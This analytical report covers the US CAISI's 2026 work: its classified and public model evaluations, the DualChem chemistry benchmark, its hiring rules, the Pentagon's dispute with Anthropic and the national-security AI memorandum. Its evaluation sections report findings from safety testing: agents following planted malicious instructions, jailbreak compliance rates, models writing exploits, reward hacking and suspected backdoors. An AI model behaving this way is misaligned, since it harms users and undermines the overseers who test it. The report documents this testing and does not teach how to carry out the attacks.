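In June 2025, Lutnick put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. The 2026 agreements, which came less than a year later, also "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" in such environments, but NIST's wording only allows for classified tests and does not guarantee them for every model.

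The main advantage of testing in a classified setting is that the questions can be secret. Someone who knows how a nerve agent is made can ask a model about the difficult steps and judge its answers without putting the questions or the right answers on a company's ordinary servers. Cyber specialists can do the same with undisclosed software flaws. But outsiders can't check the work, and even the developer may learn only that its model failed if none of its staff have the clearance to see the details.

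Three groups can expect to see at least some results. Developers receive findings because the agreements aim partly to encourage voluntary improvements to their products. CAISI's own staff and evaluators from other agencies see the tests they work on. Officials elsewhere in government get reports and briefings, since NIST also wants the agreements to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. The public sees results only if CAISI decides to publish them.

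In June 2026 Trump created a second, more secretive channel for cyber testing with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order has a small group of security officials build a classified test of advanced cyber abilities. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days of access to any model above a secret threshold before first releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

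The NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch the agency's mistakes. Liu wants the Pentagon to bring in government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers, and NIST to help write public criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, but several of these centres already have secure facilities and government contracts.

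Liu's proposal would make the tests more reliable but not more civilian, because several of the centres work mainly for the Pentagon. The NSA has been seeking a larger role. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency had a key part in the new voluntary programme and that its deputy director did not say which companies had joined. For a researcher who wants to influence how intelligence agencies judge AI, the most important cyber tests may now happen at the NSA, with CAISI in a supporting role at best.

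### How CAISI tested a Chinese model

CAISI's public reports show its methods in more detail than anything available on the classified work. Most of them cover Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, a model with publicly downloadable weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it published the results on 1 May in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

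The testers ran the model on rented cloud hardware, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. They reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for mistakes in their setup. They had also committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five fields, so they couldn't pick the ones on which a Chinese model happened to do badly. Two of the benchmarks were kept private, because a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training. One of these two was PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

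| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
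| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To turn these scores into one number, CAISI used a version of item response theory, which examiners use to estimate how able students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

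A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converted abilities to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's figures had put it level with models only two months old. But the eight-month figure depends a good deal on the choice of tests. CAISI weighted each field equally, and V4 Pro did worst in cyber and abstract reasoning, which had one benchmark each. CAISI also estimated the cyber score from only some of the tasks. V4 Pro scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test.

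### Safety or competition

The V4 Pro evaluation served competition more than safety. It compared prices but did not test safeguards. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Price matters to companies choosing a supplier and to officials worried about American market share, but it has little bearing on whether the model is dangerous.

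The estimate of the lag is also useful for safety. A company can't withdraw a model's weights once it has released them, and users can remove the model's refusals. If Chinese open models trail the American frontier by eight months, defenders have roughly that long after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before anyone can use it without a company monitoring them.

The price comparison is also modest evidence of CAISI's independence. In September 2025, CAISI tested three earlier DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. Lutnick used the release to declare that "American AI dominates". By the following May, DeepSeek had the price advantage, and CAISI listed that among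 its key findings. Publishing an unflattering price comparison is a milder test of independence, though, than reporting that an American company's new model is unsafe.

The 2025 evaluation had more to do with security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results matter to any potential user, including an army. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has more to do with propaganda than with safety as most researchers understand it.

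The July 2026 reports were closer to ordinary safety work. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But CAISI reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

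Later that month CAISI and AISI tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected organisations. The institutes published the assessment on 23 July and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, so defenders had a few days' warning that a model able to attack small, weakly protected networks on its own was about to become freely available.

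### DualChem

The most recent public product of CAISI's partnerships is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published on 28 October 2026. Scale and the institute had announced a joint research agreement in February 2025, before the institute was renamed CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the first subject. ABC News noted that CAISI had stopped publishing its own model reports by the time DualChem came out.

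DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesising substances. Experts selected them and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Older benchmarks tend to use plainly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. DualChem's questions could come from either a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm, because the same process can produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale keeps the data private so that developers can't train on it.

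Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models answered about half of them correctly, and the best model answered roughly 67% correctly. The models and the experts often disagreed about how dangerous a question was. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

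The refusal results are more informative about safety than the accuracy scores. A model that recognizes a danger and answers anyway needs different training, rather than the better knowledge it would need if it had missed the danger. The benchmark is less informative about uplift for novices, which Scale's research lead named as one of the project's questions, because answering written questions correctly is very different from helping a beginner make something in a laboratory.

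This kind of project fits the middle path well. It concerns a weapon that nearly every country has banned, its results help developers fix their safeguards, and the company could describe those results in public. Much of CAISI's other work has at least one of these features, but few projects have all three.

### What a post requires

CAISI has stricter requirements for applicants than AISI does. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's newest name, jobs are open only to American citizens and are in person, at offices in Washington and San Francisco. A foreign researcher who wants this kind of work has a much better chance at AISI.

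The two most sensitive teams also require a security clearance. NIST advertised for a cyber expert with a current TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to top-secret information and to intelligence that agencies share only on a restricted basis. It set the same condition for the post of *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, advertised in May 2026 at $121,785 to $197,200 a year. For both posts, NIST requires a drug test and a confidential financial disclosure.

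The requirement for a current clearance is hard to meet because Americans can't apply for this clearance on their own. An agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them, so most people who hold one got it through a military, intelligence or defence-contracting job. The cyber post also required at least a year's experience in attack techniques such as finding vulnerabilities or writing exploits. A safety researcher who has avoided defence work would probably not qualify, and these posts are more realistic for people leaving national-security work than for those trying to enter it.

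The cyber notice also contains the clearest written evidence against separation, since it states that the postholder's findings would inform "federal defensive and offensive cyber strategies". AISI's published plans for its cyber team do not list offence as a use of the results. Measuring a model's abilities is still threat assessment, and NIST didn't ask the postholder to carry out attacks, but the job would not suit someone who objects to supplying evidence for them. The biologist's duties are easier to accept: designing tests, coordinating with other agencies and advising CAISI's leaders on benefits and risks.

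Neither notice mentions limits on publication, but the clearance comes with them. People with access to this kind of intelligence sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement and must submit their writing for government review if it might draw on what they learned. An academic who moved to one of these teams would find it harder to show later employers what they had done, and even harder to warn the public about a dangerous result.

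Other teams offer more ordinary research careers. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, an advert for an AI research scientist on the Applied Systems team, lists research papers for publication among the expected output. That team studies how people use AI in real settings and briefs the intelligence agencies on measurement. The Agent Security team works on hijacking and on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Reward hacking is probably the closest of CAISI's listed subjects to alignment.

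NIST may require new cyber staff to serve a trial year, after which they lose the job unless they receive written certification that keeping them advances the public interest. The agency can consider its own needs and interests in that decision. A first-year employee who found something embarrassing to the government would have good reason to hesitate before pushing for action on it.

By 30 September 2026 none of CAISI's six teams was hiring. The Applied Systems team still took part in a research associateship programme run by the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August.

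## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic and the June memorandum

CAISI shares a taskforce with the Pentagon, so defence officials can learn what its testers find. Two episodes in 2026 give some idea of how much this influences large government decisions about military AI. Anthropic had let CAISI test its models since 2024, but in February and March the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. In June President Trump told the security agencies to adopt AI faster and chose the bodies that would set the tests.

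An institute's "influence" on a military can mean that it informs the military, advises it, or has the power to stop it. CAISI *informs* the Pentagon if it reports that a model often obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document, but officers are free to ignore the report. It *advises* the Pentagon if officers ask whether they should use the model and hear a recommendation before they decide. It can *stop* the Pentagon only if the model can't go into service without CAISI's consent. The middle path needs information that arrives in time to affect a decision, and preferably advice. It doesn't need a veto, though some researchers may assume that a government safety body has one.

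### How the dispute began

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of versions for national-security users.

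Anthropic gave these users looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce them.

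In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. He also argued that AI made things possible in surveillance that existing law had never addressed, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

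The Pentagon mostly argued that the government decides how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto over operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, made a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argued that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a reasonable worry for any army that depends on a few companies, but it is also a reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to make that easy.

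On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

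Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out at agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the justification afterwards. His four-page memo of 2 March called the company a hostile party that might disable or alter Claude during a war. Under the Pentagon's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have made that risk assessment. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

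### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, as Anthropic (2026) set out in its appeal brief. The law in the California case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national-security system. The law in the Washington case comes from a 2018 act on federal supply-chain security.

In California, Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the sabotage law is aimed at covert attacks and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to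 the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

He could say so because the other designation was still in force after the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend it. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

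The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. But the government conceded in California that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose the wider boycott, a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in mid-November.

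### CAISI's part in the dispute

CAISI has no documented role in these events, and Lin's account of the facts doesn't mention it. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, appears only as one of the agencies Anthropic sued, after several Commerce offices removed Anthropic's products in early March.

The silence is fairly strong evidence about the official grounds for the designation, because the government had to give the court the record that justified its decision. Lin found that the entire rationale came from Michael's memo. The only supporting document from before the announcement was a due-diligence report dated 26 February, which came from a private vendor rather than the government's own civilian testers and contained no evidence of the risks Michael described.

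The silence is much weaker evidence about private conversations. A CAISI official could have told a Pentagon colleague on the taskforce that Claude was or wasn't sound without leaving a trace in the record. The silence also doesn't show that CAISI tried to be heard and failed. Perhaps nobody asked, or its leaders saw no reason to step into a fight between the president and a company.

CAISI did have relevant skills. Michael warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and CAISI already had the job of looking for backdoors in adversaries' models. Testers could also partly examine Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, by measuring how often the model misidentifies a target in a simulation or carries on after its orders have changed.

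But better testing might not have changed the result. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The government then relied instead on the risk that a future version might arrive with hidden flaws. Tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, so this worry has some basis, but the government conceded that it applies to every vendor. That left "trust" as the only objection specific to Anthropic, and a technical evaluation can do little to address it.

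CAISI's own work with Anthropic continued, and in July it was still publishing test results for the company's models while the Pentagon defended its ban in court. Lin also cited news reports from April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Anthropic's newer Mythos model. A CAISI researcher could probably have kept studying Claude throughout the dispute without visibly affecting whether the armed forces used it.

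### The June memorandum

The second episode is a better test of reach, because it was a planned policy and the White House had time to decide which bodies it wanted involved. Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national-security role, and it sets out four policies:

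- *Adoption*: give staff the most advanced models "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers to using them.
- *Adaptation*: build on commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and develop systems internally where those won't do.
- *Assurance*: make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval.
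- *Accountability*: keep commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, with no unauthorised surveillance or built-in ideological bias.

The dispute with Anthropic clearly influenced the third policy. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing, so an agency could keep examining a company's model after deciding not to rely on it.

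Some of the memorandum's assurance language covers topics that safety researchers already study. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. It directs agencies to prioritise research on both. Controllability is close to the problem of loss of control, and steerability is close to alignment, although the memorandum mainly addresses whether a system will carry out its mission.

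Most of the work had a deadline of 90 or 120 days, which fell on 3 September and 3 October.

| Task | Who has to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of war | 3 September |
| Write rules for governing AI in national-security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September |
| Plan for more computing power and a test range for national-security AI | The president's science adviser and budget director, with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA | 3 September |
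| Speed up the purchase of leading models from several vendors | Secretary of war, director of national intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence branches | 3 October |
| Write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of national intelligence, secretary of war and NSA director | 3 October |
| Submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | Secretary of war, through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October |

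The last row matters most for the middle path. Whoever writes the standard tests decides which faults the armed forces look for, and Trump gave that job to the defence and intelligence agencies. The memorandum does not mention CAISI or NIST. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, including the treasury secretary and the head of the federal personnel office, but not the commerce secretary.

This was a step down for the institute. Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which Trump replaced, had made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary safety testing. CAISI kept that role under Lutnick's 2025 instructions, so it still tests the companies' models, but it lost its place in the president's own instructions on national-security AI. Even under Biden, the institute had no power to approve or reject a military system.

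CAISI may still be able to advise indirectly on the new testing methods. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director review the methods before publication, and Lutnick had already invited both officials to co-manage CAISI. CAISI's experts could comment on a draft through them, but only if these two political appointees wanted their advice.

Outside readers disagreed more about the memorandum's safeguards than about its direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), thought the memorandum paid only "lip service" to civil liberties. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, was more favourable and pointed to the updated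 military policies and the hiring of technical staff.

The memorandum's hiring plans could interest researchers considering a civilian institute. It orders the personnel office to start work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of experts from outside government who would help with national-security problems as needed. A member might advise an agency without becoming a permanent employee. But the agency would presumably choose the problem, so the reserve could give researchers more reach into national-security work than CAISI does, with less separation from the agencies.

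### How the Pentagon tests and approves AI

The Pentagon had its own ways of checking AI long before the June memorandum, and it had used several of them on Anthropic and Claude. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a top-secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, approved Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. A month later the Pentagon's digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

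Those steps concern the company, the cloud service and the contract. Each new model Anthropic supplies goes through separate tests. According to the district court, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with that of people and earlier models. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests. The Pentagon decides whether to use the model.

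CAISI could help with this kind of assurance work, but the Pentagon has some good reasons to do it alone. A general evaluation of Claude can't show whether the model will summarise intercepted messages correctly on a particular classified network, and the people who know what a good summary looks like work for the agency. However, the same department wants the model, tests it and approves it, so a tester who finds a serious fault may have to delay something that senior officials have promised to deliver quickly.

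Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, face an additional check under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many such weapons need approval from senior defence officials before development starts and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The June memorandum ordered a new version of the directive. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that this could radically change the American approach.

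The Pentagon also has an independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to the secretary and Congress. Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025. That left fewer people outside the programmes who could challenge an optimistic test result while the department was trying to buy AI faster.

Congress has added some oversight through the annual defence authorisation acts. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess and oversee its AI models and to write a common framework for assessing them. It also created a steering committee on the longer-term course of AI, including systems that might match or exceed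 human abilities. These provisions give the Pentagon more reason to want good evaluations, and CAISI could supply some of them, but none of the provisions requires CAISI's approval before a model is used.

On the public record, CAISI can inform the Pentagon, mainly through the taskforce and its evaluations. It may sometimes advise, but no published case shows the Pentagon changing a decision on its advice. It can't stop the Pentagon from acting, though several others can, at least in part: officials who review autonomous weapons, commanders who refuse to use a system, Congress when it withholds money, and courts when an order breaks the law. A company can also decline to sell, as Anthropic did when it rejected the new terms. Hegseth treated even that as an attempt to seize "veto power", so he would be unlikely to welcome a veto from CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department.

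### The British equivalent

In Britain the Ministry of Defence approves its own AI. Its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires the main defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for using AI properly and to refer the riskiest proposals to top officials or ministers. Military lawyers separately review whether new weapons would comply with international law. AISI has no publicly documented vote in these decisions and no legal power to block a system. It can inform the ministry through its work with Dstl, and the ministry can ask for its advice, but a defence minister could disregard a worrying AISI report as freely as Hegseth could disregard one from CAISI.

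## The end of public reports from the US institute

During 2026, CAISI mostly lost the option of publishing findings that the Pentagon ignored. Once a finding was public, members of Congress, journalists and other researchers could ask why nobody had acted on it. Over the same months, CAISI lost two directors, took a new name and moved closer to the White House. The government has confirmed some of these changes, but the evidence for others comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

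### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Burns started on a Monday and was out by that Thursday. Unnamed people told the Washington Post that the White House had forced the departure because officials were worried about Burns's time at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

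*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder official version, in which a Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The department admits that it changed its mind, but only anonymous accounts describe the White House's part in the decision and its motive.

Such an appointment raises a legitimate concern about conflicts of interest, since the director oversees tests of a former employer's products and those of its rivals. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the reported worry was about Anthropic, which was then suing the administration over the Pentagon's ban. If the anonymous accounts are right, the White House was at least partly concerned about loyalty. The many safety researchers who have worked at Anthropic would have reason to wonder how far they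 could rise at CAISI.

Chris Fall, who took over the same month, had a much more military background. He had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and led on defence programmes at the White House science office, according to MeriTalk. He had also run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term and came to CAISI from the research nonprofit MITRE.

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), but the department gave no reason. It told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. Raman had only joined NIST in June.

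Quartz (2026) reported that the department had promised to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks. Nearly sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISI still had none. The vacancy matters for publication because someone has to argue for releasing an awkward report. An acting director who also runs a much larger agency has less time to do this, and a newcomer has less standing to persuade others.

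### What stopped and what still came out

The end of CAISI's public reports is harder to date than the departures. CAISI was reportedly told in June to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. No such policy has been announced, but the timing fits a letter from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina. On 30 June Budd asked the national cyber director and the president's science adviser to let CAISI resume publishing its findings on frontier models, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his office.

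CAISI still published its July assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, with results for American models as a comparison. So either any instruction in June was narrower than a complete ban, or someone made an exception for reports on Chinese models. The wider halt in publication came later. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and said Congress's questions about this dated from August. But Budd's letter shows that at least one senator had noticed a gap by the end of June.

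When the Associated Press asked about CAISI, the White House did not answer its specific questions. It sent a statement about Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

Some work connected with CAISI still reached the public. NIST released an evaluation platform in July, and Scale AI published the DualChem benchmark in October. Both are useful to other testers, but neither is a government judgement on a particular new model. Scale controlled the DualChem publication, so DualChem's release shows little about what CAISI's own staff may release.

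CAISI never published most of its evaluations, so researchers who joined before June would already have done much of their work for a restricted audience. In 2026, its staff could no longer publish the others either. Those public reports had been outsiders' only evidence of the quality of the unpublished work.

### Closer to the White House

Around April, the month Burns left, Lutnick invited the White House's science and cyber directors, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISI, according to a senior Commerce official who spoke to The Information. By the end of June, Budd was writing to them about CAISI's publications, which suggests that people in Congress already saw them as the ones to ask.

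A White House official told The Information that October's plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and was meant to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Reuters, which relayed the official's account, could not immediately reach the White House or the department. The two former officials who told the Associated Press in November about the informal reporting to a White House office spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

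The two accounts are compatible. One describes moving three named posts, which would leave a record, and the other describes an informal reporting line, which might not. If a White House aide asks to delay a report while the organisation chart still shows the Commerce Department in charge, a CAISI employee may not know who made the decision or how to appeal against it.

By contrast, the new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is official. "Super Intelligence" comes from Trump's preferred term for AI. Reuters was already using the new name on 12 October.

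Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has publicly shown that the White House changed a finding, but without regular reports outsiders would find it very hard to notice such a change.

Others think being near the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because Trump left CAISI out of his June memorandum on national-security AI, and an office that has had three heads in seven months is easy to overlook. A CAISI scientist who works for Kratsios and Cairncross might get a warning to the right people within a day, while a public report might take weeks and still never reach them.

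The money had not arrived by November, though. Closeness to those officials also improves a finding's reach most when the finding suits the White House, so it should matter less to a researcher who expects to deliver unwelcome results.

### The confidential testing framework

CAISI also has a role in a system for testing new models under rules that the public can't read, but the government has not described that role. The system is based on Trump's executive order of 2 June, which called for a voluntary framework for early government access to models. Mondaq explains that the order followed the arrival of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that the administration presented the order as consistent with its general dislike of regulation.

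*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The order called for officials to work out the framework with AI developers, but there is no public list of the negotiators on either side.

White House staff went over the finished text with invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia attended. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in the text and had only a general expectation that the rules would cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and risks from insiders.

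Later press reports gave more detail, which the nonprofit Protect Democracy summarised for a court in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). They too rely on people who attended or heard about private meetings:

- The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining those terms.
- It leaves out open models, and does not restrict one after its release.
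- During the government's 30-day review, the company limits its own employees' access to the model.
- The company keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs every use.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

If the last point is right, it weakens CAISI's position, because a tester who finds a fault has no obvious person to persuade and any of the other offices could decide that the fault doesn't matter. The framework also excludes open models, so it would not have covered Kimi K3, which CAISI assessed in public, though it covers the strongest American models.

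The framework is voluntary in that a developer can legally refuse to join, but after June it would have to consider what the government might do next. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, a Commerce Department bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic had to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Protect Democracy told the court that the government had never used the power this way before. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new models to approved partners. The title of Conner's (2026) article in *The Many Open Questions* goes further and calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

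### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy tried to get the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. On 7 August it sent requests to the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked about the framework's rules, participants and legal authority, and about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which AI companies help find and fix software flaws.

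The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None of the four had produced a record when Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group supports rigorous safety tests but objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

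The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. Five days later, Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month. In a letter of 30 October, the cyber director's office said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index.

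| Records withheld | Pages | Date | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, the only record offered on legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved early users | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the information-sharing law, confidential business information |

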